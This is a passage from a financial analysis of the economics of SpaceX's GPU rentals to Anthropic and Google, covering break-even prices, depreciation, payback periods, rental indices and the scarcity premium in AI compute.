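A single quarter's figures can be misleading because SpaceX pays for some equipment months before switching it on. Over the year to June 2026, its capacity rose by a gigawatt. SpaceX's AI capital expenditure was $23.5 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Live in the Future, and $12.7 billion in all of 2025, according to Tunguz. The added capacity therefore cost between $23.5 million and $36.2 million per megawatt, or $42,000 to $65,000 per GPU, depending on how much of the 2025 spending went toward it. The true cost could be higher if SpaceX leased some chips instead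 of buying them.

CoreWeave is the best available guide to running costs. Its 2025 running costs of about $2.88 billion, divided by the 850 megawatts it had active at the end of the year, come to $3.4 million per megawatt, or about $6,000 per GPU. Dividing by year-end power understates the cost, since CoreWeave had less power active for most of the year, but the figure also includes rent on many of CoreWeave's buildings, whereas SpaceX's capital expenditure already includes buildings. The table compares the original example with a more expensive case based on these figures.

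| Years of rent | $50,000 installed, $4,000 a year to run | $70,000 installed, $6,000 a year to run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.75 | $5.29 |
| 3 | $2.75 | $3.90 |
| 4 | $2.26 | $3.21 |
| 5 | $1.96 | $2.79 |
| 6 | $1.77 | $2.52 |

Anthropic's price of $5.27 is about twice the five-year break-even price in the expensive case, and Google's $11.46 is about four times that break-even price. Even if the chips earned rent for only two years, Anthropic's price would almost cover their cost. The Anthropic contract is probably more profitable than this, because many of its chips are Hoppers, which cost less than Blackwells.

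A GPU's useful life affects the price more than the required return does. In the $50,000 example, raising the return from 10% to 15% adds 20 cents to the five-year price, while shortening the life from five years to three adds 79 cents. Idle time matters too. Anthropic and Google pay for every hour while their contracts last, but if SpaceX could sell only 80% of the hours afterwards, every price in the table would rise by a quarter.

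### How many years a GPU earns rent

Companies choose how many years they depreciate their chips over, and auditors check whether the choice is reasonable. In their 2025 accounts, Alphabet and Microsoft used up to six years for servers, and Meta used five and a half. Amazon moved to six years in 2024 but cut some equipment to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. CoreWeave uses six years.

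Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that cloud companies depreciate their GPUs over too many years. He said Nvidia releases better chips so often that a GPU's useful life is only two or three years. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

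Assuming a longer useful life for a server raises reported profit without bringing in cash. A $300,000 server adds $50,000 a year to expenses if its cost is spread over six years, and $100,000 a year if it is spread over three. If the owner assumes six years but the server stops earning after three, the owner has to record the remaining half of the cost as a loss, and the profits reported in those first three years were too high.

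Burry's critics reply that companies go on using old chips long after better ones appear. CoreWeave's Michael Intrator said in November 2025 that its A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, were fully booked. When a contract for some H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price. These examples are evidence against assuming a fixed useful life of two or three years. But Intrator benefits if people believe the chips last longer, and both examples come from a time when GPUs were scarce.

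During a shortage, almost any working chip is worth running, because once the owner has bought it, it only has to earn more than its running cost. That cost is 46 to 68 cents an hour in the two cases above. But a chip can stay fully booked for six years and still be a bad investment if it earns 80 cents an hour in the last three. Continued use therefore shows that a chip has some value left, but estimating that value requires knowing its rent.

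Resale prices measure the remaining value more directly, because a buyer pays for the rent that the chip can still earn. If the owner sells the hardware for S after L years, the yearly cost of the hardware becomes

(K − S / (1 + r)^L) × a

If the owner in the $50,000 example rents out the GPU for three years and then sells it for $20,000, the break-even price falls from $2.75 to $2.06, close to the $1.96 for a five-year life. A used price of about 40% of the original cost after three years would therefore support assuming a life of nearly five years. If the GPU sold for $5,000, the break-even price would fall only to $2.58, and Burry would be nearly right. Like rents, however, used prices are an imperfect guide to a GPU's useful life, because buyers pay more for old chips when new ones are hard to get.

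The first chips at Colossus 1 went into service in 2024, and by 2026 the site was poorly suited to training SpaceX's own models. Anthropic still agreed to pay $15 billion a year for capacity that included the site. The chips had lost some of their value for the most demanding work but were still valuable to a tenant.

Electricity also affects how long a chip stays in use. If an owner has more GPUs than it can power, it should replace an old chip as soon as a new one can earn more from the same electricity. If it has spare power, it can run both. Musk said on the August call that SpaceX wants far more power and cooling than its GPUs need. He set a tentative target of 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and expected the GPUs themselves to need closer to 10. If SpaceX achieves this, it will have less reason to retire its old chips early. Musk also predicted that even an H100 might one day run AI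 comparable to a human engineer, which would give old chips a long life.

The useful life SpaceX chooses for its equipment has a large effect on its profits. The company spent $32.3 billion on AI in the second and third quarters of 2026. If all of that were equipment already in service, it would add $1.3 billion a quarter in depreciation over six years, $1.6 billion over five or $2.7 billion over three. The true charges will be lower at first, because SpaceX does not depreciate equipment until it is ready for use, and buildings last much longer than chips. Even so, the difference between the six-year and three-year quarterly charges is about three times the AI segment's operating income in the third quarter.

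### Whether new capacity pays back in under a year

Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, said on the August call that the company was getting "less than a one-year payback" on new spending for computing. The payback period is the time that an investment takes to earn back its cost:

payback in years = installed cost / (yearly rent − yearly running cost)

| Price per GPU-hour | $50,000 installed, $4,000 a year to run | $70,000 installed, $6,000 a year to run |
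|---|---|---|
| $5.27 (Anthropic, original terms) | 14 months | 21 months |
| $11.46 (Google) | 6 months | 9 months |

Johnsen's claim is plausible at Google's price, even with the more expensive hardware, but it does not hold at Anthropic's original price if the hardware costs $50,000 or more per GPU. The second result does not contradict the claim, because Johnsen was speaking of new capacity and Anthropic's contract began with chips that SpaceX already owned.

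Another way to test the claim is to use Musk's guess that Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell, would bring in $30 to $50 per watt. He did not name a period, but the natural reading is a year, which gives $30 million to $50 million per megawatt annually. After running costs of $3.4 million per megawatt a year, SpaceX would recover its second-quarter cost of $39.6 million per megawatt in 10 to 18 months. To recover it within a year, SpaceX would need rent above $43 per watt, which is in the upper half of Musk's range. If the cost was only $36.2 million per megawatt, as the full-year figures allow, about $40 per watt would be enough.

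Johnsen did not say what his cost figure includes. Bavto points out that it might cover only the GPUs, or also land, power equipment, cooling and financing. Leaving out the buildings and power equipment would shorten the payback, though not by much if SpaceX builds as cheaply as it has claimed. Johnsen may also have used revenue before running costs, but that would make a smaller difference because running costs are only 6% of Google's fee in the expensive case.

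Reaching payback also depends on the customer staying long enough. Google's minimum commitment is six payments totaling $5.5 billion. The 110,000 GPUs it rents cost between $5.5 billion and $7.7 billion, at $50,000 to $70,000 each. After running costs, the committed payments recover between about two-thirds and nearly all of that. At the higher price, SpaceX needs Google to stay about three months beyond its minimum commitment to recover the full cost.

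The $6.7 billion of new business that SpaceX announced in August has the same limitation. Johnsen said the revenue would come in over six months, with payments starting to rise in October. If the hardware takes nine months to pay back its cost, SpaceX will have to rent it out again after the contract ends to recover the rest. It will probably find a new customer if the shortage continues.

### What a short payback leaves out

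The payback period excludes what a chip earns after it has recovered its cost. A $70,000 GPU that costs $6,000 a year to run and earns Google's price in its first year pays for itself in nine months in all three cases below. The table shows the present value of its income at a 10% required return, minus the cost of the hardware.

| After the first year | Gain per GPU | Gain on 110,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
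| Rent stays at $11.46 for four more years | $288,000 | $31.6 billion |
| Rent falls to $2.79 for four more years | $69,000 | $7.6 billion |
| Rent only covers running costs | $16,000 | $1.7 billion |

The best case is worth about 18 times as much as the worst. Johnsen's claim is consistent with all three cases, so an investor cannot use it to judge which one to expect.

It does show that the risk of losing money on these chips is small if the first customer stays for a year. Johnsen compared the spending with cost of goods sold, the direct costs of what a company sells in a period. This is a sensible comparison for a chip that pays for itself in a year. But if SpaceX buys new chips every year, each purchase has to pay for itself at the rents customers are paying then.

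### The deleted figure of $2.7 million per megawatt

PitchBook, a financial data company, inferred an even shorter payback from an early draft of SpaceX's prospectus. The draft put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, a figure SpaceX later deleted. PitchBook concluded that Anthropic's fee of $1.25 billion a month would repay SpaceX's AI infrastructure in under a month, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure*.

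The $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly excludes the chips. In the draft, SpaceX described it as "data center construction costs" and compared it with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million per megawatt. A megawatt supplies about 550 GPUs at 1.8 kilowatts each, so the figure works out to about $4,900 per GPU, a small fraction of what an Nvidia data-center chip costs. The $2.7 million is also less than a tenth of the $39.6 million per megawatt that SpaceX spent in the second quarter. Musk wanted spare power and cooling because GPUs are expensive compared with the rest of a data center, which also suggests that the chips are a separate and much larger cost.

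PitchBook's payback estimates are slightly inconsistent, because 2.2 months at double the cost implies 1.1 months at the original cost, not the "under a month" it reported. The 2.2-month estimate also implies a site of about 510 megawatts. At SpaceX's second-quarter spending per megawatt, such a site would cost about $20 billion, and Anthropic's fee would take 16 months to cover it, or 18 months after deducting running costs. PitchBook also combined the construction cost of Colossus II with rent that Anthropic pays partly for Colossus 1.

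The deleted figure is more useful as evidence of how cheaply SpaceX can build. It is $9.6 million per megawatt below the industry benchmark, a saving of about $17,000 per GPU. A building outlasts several generations of chips, so the saving can be spread over 15 years. At a 10% return, it comes to about 26 cents per GPU-hour. SpaceX could keep this advantage after the shortage ends, because its costs would still be lower than those of a competitor that paid the benchmark price. The saving would matter more at a rent of $2.79, where it is about 9% of the rent, than at $11.46, where it is about 2%.

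Building data centers quickly is worth more when rents are high. According to SpaceX's draft prospectus, the first Colossus II cluster took 91 days to build, while an ordinary 100-megawatt data center on a new site takes about two years. Having 110,000 GPUs ready six months earlier brings in $5.5 billion from a customer paying Google's fee. The construction saving on those GPUs, which need about 200 megawatts, is $1.9 billion. But SpaceX gains from finishing early only if a customer is ready to pay.

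### What the AI segment's results reveal

SpaceX reports its rental business in its AI segment, which it renamed Super Intelligence in the third quarter. The segment's results improved quickly in 2026, but its capital expenditure was still far larger than its revenue.

| AI segment, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.82 billion | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
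| Operating profit or loss | −$2.47 billion | −$1.26 billion | +$0.43 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $7.7 billion | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion |

Gerut (2026) reports the first-quarter loss in *SpaceX revenue surges to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations*. The third-quarter profit of $431 million fits the company's totals. SpaceX had operating income of $2.79 billion, and Gerut reports that $2.37 billion of it came from the segment that includes Starlink. That leaves about $420 million for AI and launches together, so the launch business roughly broke even.

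Rental made SpaceX's second quarter look especially good. The new agreements brought in $1.6 billion, nearly all of the $1.74 billion increase in revenue from the quarter before, and the segment's loss shrank by $1.21 billion, or about 70 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The loss shrank this much because SpaceX was already recording depreciation on many of the chips before Anthropic became a customer.

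In the third quarter, revenue rose by another $5.0 billion and the operating result improved by $1.7 billion, or 34 cents per extra dollar of revenue. This could mean new rental capacity is less profitable than existing capacity, but other parts of the segment changed at the same time. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, which it had agreed to buy for $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Such a purchase adds the acquired company's costs and usually a yearly charge for assets such as its software and customer relationships. SpaceX was also still expanding the computing it uses for Grok.

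SpaceX's published revenue categories do not separate GPU rental from Grok and Cursor. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) divides the segment's third-quarter revenue into $538 million of advertising, which comes from X, and $7.02 billion of "solutions and infrastructure", which includes all three. Customer B, probably Anthropic, paid about $5.0 billion, so rental was at least 71% of that category if the whole payment was for computing. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* also describes rental as the main source of SpaceX's AI revenue.

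Costs are even harder to divide. The segment had about $7.1 billion of costs in the third quarter, including depreciation, electricity, and pay for researchers and the staff who run X. Grok and outside customers can use the same sites, and sometimes the same chips at different times, so SpaceX would have to choose how to split the cost between them. Rental would look extremely profitable if SpaceX assigned most of the depreciation to Grok, but much worse if it assigned rental the costs of idle capacity and unfinished sites on top of the capacity tenants use.

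The cost of a single GPU gives a better estimate of the operating margin. A $70,000 GPU depreciated over five years costs $14,000 a year, plus $6,000 a year to run. That leaves a margin of about 57% at Anthropic's original price and 80% at Google's. If the GPU lasts only three years, the margins fall to 36% and 71%. All four margins are before interest and tax, and all are far above the segment's 6%.

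If Customer B's $5.0 billion earned a margin of 57%, it produced an operating profit of about $2.8 billion, and the rest of the segment lost about $2.4 billion. That is close to the segment's loss in the first quarter, before the new rental agreements began. But the similarity is limited evidence for a 57% margin, because the first-quarter loss included depreciation on chips that SpaceX has since rented out, and the third-quarter results included Cursor. The segment's published total is also consistent with a rental margin well above or below 57%.

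SpaceX also reports *adjusted EBITDA*, its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs, such as shares granted to employees. In the second quarter, the AI segment had adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion, about 45% of its revenue, but an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Live in the Future notes that the 45% margin resembles a mature cloud company's only because it leaves out depreciation. Adjusted EBITDA therefore shows whether rental revenue covers the running costs, but not whether it also covers the cost of the chips.

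## How much of the rental price is due to scarcity

Anthropic and Google both pay SpaceX far more than the break-even price. The excess is the scarcity premium, which depends on how many GPUs are for rent and how much customers will pay for them.

### Why rents can rise so far above cost

New capacity takes months or years to build, so the number of GPUs for rent is nearly fixed in the short run. The rental price therefore settles at what the last customer to get a GPU is willing to pay, regardless of what the chips cost.

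Suppose owners have 1,000 GPUs to rent. One group of customers wants 800 of them and would pay up to $10 an hour for each, a second wants 600 at up to $5, and a third wants 600 at up to $2. The owners need some of the $5 customers to rent out all their GPUs, so competition brings everyone's rent to about $5. If the owners add 500 GPUs, they also need some of the $2 customers, and the rent falls to about $2. The 50% increase in supply cuts the rent by 60%, even though every customer values computing as much as before.

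If the break-even price is $2.79, the owners in this example go from a premium of $2.21 to a loss of 79 cents when the rent falls from $5 to $2. They still rent out their chips at $2 because that covers the running cost, but they stop buying new ones until rents recover.

The economist Alfred Marshall called income of this kind a *quasi-rent*. High income from a machine lasts only until other people have built enough machines, unlike rent from land, which can last indefinitely because nobody can make more land. Strictly, a quasi-rent is all income above the running cost, including the money that pays back the purchase price of the hardware, so it is larger than the scarcity premium.

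The premium can rise only as far as customers are willing to pay. According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. SemiAnalysis helps AI developers find GPUs to rent, so it knows the market well but also has an interest in it. Its argument is also weaker than it looks, because the least valuable use that still gets a chip sets the rent, and that use may return far less than five times its cost.

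### Rents since 2023

The H100, a Hopper chip, has the longest price record. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with a price history for one-year contracts and for a composite index, which combines prices from many sellers. The last column of the table shows the one-year contract price minus $1.96, the five-year break-even price in the earlier example of a $50,000 GPU.

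| H100, per GPU-hour | Composite index | One-year contract (midpoint) | Contract minus break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.98 | +$1.02 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.35 | +$0.39 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.00 | +$0.04 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.70 | −$0.26 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.35 | +$0.39 |
| April 2026 | not given | $2.40 | +$0.44 |

On these assumptions, the premium on a one-year contract was about a dollar in late 2023 and had almost disappeared a year later. By October 2025, owners were no longer recovering their full costs. The price then rose almost 40% in five months. The 2023 premium was probably smaller than the table suggests, because buyers paid more for H100s during that year's shortage.

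H100 rents have changed little since the spring. An index from Ornn, which tracks and trades computing prices, peaked at $2.94 on May 25 and then fell by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October. The latest reading, for November 28, is $2.95.

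Blackwell rents rose much more. Tunguz (2026) found that Ornn's price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (TMTPost) cites data from Silicon Data, another price-tracking company, showing that the current, or *spot*, price of renting a B200 rose a further 28% between May and November. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the November 28 reading as $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300.

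But at the end of November, the market began to show signs of weakness. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter article *AI* that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and that Anthropic is handing back chips. The non-cancelable periods in Anthropic's agreements run into 2027, so Anthropic would need SpaceX's consent to return chips under those agreements early. If Anthropic is already reducing its capacity, its committed payments are a much better guide to SpaceX's income than the $120.5 billion ceiling.

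Prices are up 28% since May, but they could still have fallen in the last few weeks if they peaked in between. Sellers with unsold servers may also offer private discounts before they lower their published prices. The B300's rental price fell 5.7% in the same week that the B200's rose 4.7%, so the weakness may have started with the newest chips.

### What the indices measure

There is no single market price for a GPU-hour. Most large customers negotiate privately, and each index collects a different part of the evidence:

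- For its one-year contract price, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. It publishes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles and checks it against actual transactions.
- SemiAnalysis updates its composite index every hour, giving large cloud companies more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. It rejects implausibly large jumps and, for the H100, adds its survey results gradually.
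- Silicon Data gathers prices from cloud companies, data centers and private rentals, then adjusts them to a standard GPU-hour.
- The October index of completed rentals covers only neoclouds and gives larger rentals more weight.
- Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, uses posted prices for 17 chip models from 75 providers and takes the median for each generation.

These methods can give opposite results. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the H100 composite fell by 4 cents while the one-year contract price rose by 65 cents. SemiAnalysis says that companies renting out GPUs on demand usually keep their prices fixed for long periods. In a shortage, their GPUs sell out before the price changes. On-demand H100s were sold out from February through April, so some of the prices in the composite were ones at which customers could not rent a GPU.

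Advertised prices can also be higher than the ones customers pay. In the October week when completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, the median advertised H100 price was $3.53. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly because they cover different sellers and dates, but anyone who valued a company's chips at the advertised price would have assumed 29% more revenue per hour than the completed rentals averaged.

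The indices differ most on Blackwell prices. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at $3.68 for April 2026, when Ornn's price was $4.95. The $9.52 price from late November also calls for caution. EconoTimes calls it an "implied" price and does not name the index behind it. In the same index, the H200 was $6.88, more than twice the price of the H100, although the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The H200 price had jumped 14.7% in a week, which suggests the index is based on few rentals. Sarı found a median posted price of only $5.45 in November for chips released since 2024, a group that also includes a much cheaper gaming card.

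### Whether anyone is pricing later years

A futures contract fixes a price today for something delivered or settled later. If GPU futures traded actively, an investor could look up what the market expects a B200 to earn in 2028. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reported that CME Group, the largest US futures exchange, planned to list contracts on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices on October 5. ICE, a rival exchange, planned H100 and H200 futures with Ornn.

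CME missed its launch date because it lacked approval from the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), according to *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell). *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had complained in August about the long review when Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, already offered a similar product. At the end of October, the exchanges were still preparing to launch and the CFTC had more than 100 responses to consider, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

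According to 杨's *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, Silicon Data publishes estimated prices up to 36 months ahead. These estimates are less reliable than futures prices, since nobody has to trade at them. 杨 also points out that nobody can store a GPU-hour. A trader who thinks oil will be more expensive next year can buy some now and store it, which ties the future price to today's. An unused GPU-hour is lost, so the rent for 2028 can be far below the rent for 2026 without giving traders an easy profit.

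Prices for contracts of different lengths give a rough forecast of future rents. From May to November, B200 spot rents rose 28%, while Silicon Data's 12-month price rose 22% and its 24-month price rose 14%. If the annual rate had been $100 for every contract length in May, the November rate would have been $122 for a one-year contract and an average of $114 for a two-year contract, implying $106 for the second year. That is about 6% more than in May, compared with the 28% rise in spot rents.

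*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects contract prices per megawatt. The last column converts them to prices per GPU using 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, the estimate used earlier for Blackwells.

| Contract | How long the customer must stay | Revenue per megawatt per year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, short contracts | 3–6 months | about $40 million | $8.22 |
| SpaceX, as estimated by HSBC | initial period, then 90 days' notice | $22–50 million | $4.52–10.27 |
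| IREN, recent contracts | 3 years | over $20 million | over $4.11 |
| IREN with Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | $3.74–3.84 |
| Nscale, average | 5 years | $13.45 million | $2.76 |
| IREN with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million | $1.99 |

Five-year customers of IREN and Nscale, which build data centers and rent out GPUs, pay a quarter to just under half of CoreWeave's short-term price. If the first year of Nvidia's contract with IREN is worth $40 million per megawatt, the other four years average about $13 million, or $2.70 per GPU-hour. That is close to the five-year break-even price of $2.79, so the contract would include a large premium for the first year and almost none after that.

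This calculation probably overstates how quickly customers expect rents to fall. Sellers accept lower rents on five-year deals because they can borrow against the contracts, and many of these contracts begin long after signing. Microsoft also signed in November 2025, when H100 rents were near their low. Nvidia is an unusual customer too, because it makes the chips IREN buys.

### Splitting SpaceX's price

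The price SpaceX charges has three parts. The first is the break-even price. The second is the general scarcity premium, which is the difference between the break-even price and the market price that other customers pay for similar chips. Every owner of those chips can collect this premium. The third is anything Anthropic or Google pays above the market price, which is for getting a very large number of GPUs at once and for any extra services.

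Anthropic's original agreement probably covered about 200,000 Hoppers and 125,000 Blackwells, as estimated earlier. At Ornn's spring prices of $2.94 and $4.95 an hour, that mix would have rented for an average of $3.71 per GPU. It would break even over five years at an average of $2.28, assuming each Hopper costs $50,000 installed and each Blackwell $70,000. The table splits Google's price in two ways because the market price of a Blackwell is uncertain.

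| Per GPU-hour | Anthropic, compared with Ornn's spring prices | Google, compared with Ornn's spring price | Google, compared with CoreWeave's short contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even price | $2.28 | $2.79 | $2.79 |
| General scarcity premium | $1.43 | $2.16 | $5.43 |
| Size and immediate delivery | $1.56 | $6.51 | $3.24 |
| Total | $5.27 | $11.46 | $11.46 |

CoreWeave's short contracts are a better comparison for Google than Ornn's April price, because they also bind the customer for only a few months and date from the autumn when Google's payments began. Ornn's price came before most of the year's rise in Blackwell rents. Google therefore probably paid closer to $3 than to $6.50 for size and immediate delivery.

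Google's extra payment is also due to scarcity, because few sellers, if any, had 110,000 GPUs ready. In an ordinary market, a customer renting that many gets a discount. So the whole amount above break-even, $2.99 an hour for Anthropic and $8.67 for Google, is a scarcity premium. Over a year, that premium comes to about $17 billion of the $26 billion in the original contracts.

The result depends heavily on how long the chips earn rent and, for Anthropic, on which chips it has.

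| Share of the price above break-even | Anthropic, all Hoppers | Anthropic, estimated mix | Anthropic, all Blackwells | Google, all Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years of rent | 29% | 18% | 0% | 54% |
| 3 years | 48% | 39% | 26% | 66% |
| 5 years | 63% | 57% | 47% | 76% |
| 6 years | 66% | 61% | 52% | 78% |

If chips earn rent for only three years, the combined premium falls from $17 billion a year to about $13 billion. Most of Google's price is premium even if hardware costs much more. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, which works out to $90,000 per GPU if each uses 1.8 kilowatts. At that cost, the five-year break-even price would be $3.40, and 70% of Google's price would still be premium.

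The assumed useful life of a GPU also depends partly on the shortage. SemiAnalysis observes that higher rents extend the useful life of existing GPUs. If the shortage ends early, rents fall and chips retire sooner, so the break-even price is higher than the five-year figure. An investor who expects the shortage to be short but still assumes long GPU lives is probably overestimating rental income.

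A fall in rent comes entirely out of the premium, because the hardware and electricity cost the same as before. SpaceX's reported cut from $15.50 to $11 lowers the rent by 29% but the premium by 35%, from $12.71 to $8.21. The premium is still about three-quarters of the rent. The new price is close to Google's $11.46, so Google had little reason at the end of November to leave for a lower price.

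### Other signs of scarcity

Rental prices for old chips help show the effect of scarcity, because customers who can easily get new chips will rent old ones only at a discount that makes up for their slower work. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years before, and some renewed for four years. By November the evidence was mixed. Silicon Data's prices for the H100 and the older A100 had risen much less since May than its prices for the B200. Sarı found that posted prices for the oldest group of chips had fallen from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06, while those for chips released from 2020 through 2023 had risen only from $1.35 to $1.60.

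In March, a B200 rented for only 28 cents an hour more than an H200, although it can do far more work. By late April the gap was $1.80, according to Tunguz, who attributes the increase to demand for the B200's larger memory as developers released bigger models. A widening gap means customers are paying for better chips instead of taking any chip they can find. Owners of new chips then earn most of the premium, and they lose it when the next generation arrives.

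Contract terms can show a shortage before prices do. In a weak market, sellers compete to fill their machines and accept short contracts. By March 2026, neoclouds could demand longer contracts, larger advance payments and start dates that suited them. Smaller AI companies agreed to contracts of more than four years and paid over 20% in advance, a share that had been unusual for contracts that long. CoreWeave was still collecting large advances in the third quarter. If new customers began to refuse to pay large advances, or to ask for exit rights like Anthropic's, sellers would be losing bargaining power even if published rents had not changed.

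Long waiting times are also a sign of scarcity. In March, customers ordering new Blackwell capacity had to wait until June or July, and buyers had already booked everything due to open before August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 Hopper GPUs, half of the providers it asked were sold out. Unsold servers in November are a sign of less scarcity, and a more direct one than a small change in an index.

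A large gap between spot and long-term rents usually means customers expect the shortage to ease, as in the B200 figures above. But some customers will pay very high spot prices for a small number of GPUs. In March, customers were competing for B200s at Amazon at $14 an hour, when Ornn's price was a fraction of that. SpaceX could not assume it would get $14 an hour for each of 100,000 GPUs.

Customers sublet GPUs in both shortages and surpluses, so subletting alone isn't evidence of scarcity. In the spring, some customers divided their clusters and rented out parts while capacity was almost impossible to find. By early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that brokers were describing AI start-ups that had reserved too much. A tenant that sublets for more than it pays is profiting from a shortage, while one that accepts less is trying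 to limit a loss and competes with SpaceX for the same customers.

### Whether the premium rewards speed and skill

SpaceX's defenders can argue that scarcity doesn't explain the whole premium. Other companies could have ordered GPUs and built data centers, but SpaceX had capacity ready when Google needed it because xAI had learned to build in months what usually takes years. If SpaceX can repeat this, part of the premium pays for an ability that competitors lack, and that part could outlast the shortage.

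The objection is somewhat convincing for the payment for size and immediate delivery, which is between $3 and $6.50 an hour on Google's contract. It is much less convincing for the general premium, because owners who built slowly also collect it. During the spring shortage, SemiAnalysis argued that all computing would be in demand "no matter the relative performance". CoreWeave's $40 million per megawatt on short contracts is well within HSBC's range for SpaceX, so SpaceX's high rents are not unique.

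Colossus 1 is the best evidence of luck, because Anthropic agreed to rent the site even though it had worked poorly for SpaceX's own training. Building it quickly took skill, but its high rent in 2026 came from a shortage that xAI could not have counted on in 2024, when it was buying chips for Grok rather than for tenants.

Several kinds of evidence would separate the two:

- If SpaceX consistently gets more than other sellers for the same chip, contract length and number of GPUs, customers are paying for something particular to SpaceX. Comparisons should use contracts signed in the same month, because rents change so quickly.
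- If rents keep falling, skilled operators should keep their machines full while others lose tenants. The unsold servers of November may provide this test soon.
- If SpaceX's Texas projects open on schedule, its building speed was not a one-time result of finding a suitable factory in Memphis.
- If SpaceX's GPUs fail less often and it owes customers fewer credits for lost time, tenants have a reason to stay at a higher price. SemiAnalysis' ClusterMAX ratings, which grade GPU cloud companies on quality, offer an outside check.

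The part of the premium that would outlast the scarcity is probably small at present. SpaceX's cheaper construction saves it about 26 cents per GPU-hour, if its deleted cost figure was accurate. Suppose that in a normal market customers would also pay 10% more than the break-even price, or another 28 cents, for its speed and reliability. Together these advantages would be worth 54 cents per GPU-hour, which would be a respectable profit in a competitive business but is only about 6% of the $8.67 premium that Google agreed to pay.

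## How long the scarcity can last

Google pays SpaceX $8.67 an hour above the break-even price. That premium will last only until there are enough GPUs to meet demand at a normal price. How long that takes depends on how fast suppliers can expand and how fast demand grows.

### What limits supply at the end of 2026

A rented GPU needs an advanced processor, fast memory, a package that joins the two, a building and a lot of electricity. Adding more of any one of these helps little if another is in short supply. On Nvidia's earnings call in November 2025, an analyst asked Jensen Huang whether power, financing, memory or chip fabrication was most likely to hold back growth. Huang said all were constraints but Nvidia could solve each by planning ahead, according to VectorShift's summary of the call.

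| Input | Rough time to add more | Next large additions or recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | 1.5 to 3 years for a new factory | TSMC's Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027, another in Taiwan in early 2028 |
| Packaging | about a year | TSMC more than doubled its capacity during 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2 to 3 years for a new factory | Micron's Idaho factory from mid-2027 |
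| Large transformers | about 2.5 years | average wait of 128 weeks in 2025 |
| Grid connection | a few years, up to 7 in the busiest areas | varies by site |
| Building | 8 months to 2.5 years | varies by builder |

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD and most other AI chip designers, is the hardest limit to get around. On its October earnings call, TSMC said demand exceeded supply even after it had checked whether customers would have the electricity and money to use the chips. It sent a team to the United States to inspect power supplies and data-center projects. It also expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, was more cautious, saying the gap between supply and demand was still large but he couldn't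 tell whether it would widen or narrow.

TSMC benefits when investors believe demand is strong, but it loses a lot of money if it builds factories that customers do not fill. That makes its forecast more reliable than one from a company that only sells GPU time. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, and it now plans to put most new capacity into its most advanced processes.

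According to 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC has about 25 projects under way and will spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Its second Arizona factory is complete and workers are installing equipment, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027. A newly announced factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028. Both will use the 3-nanometer process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin. Since a processor takes several months to make, package and install in a server, few GPUs from the Arizona factory will be available to rent before 2028.

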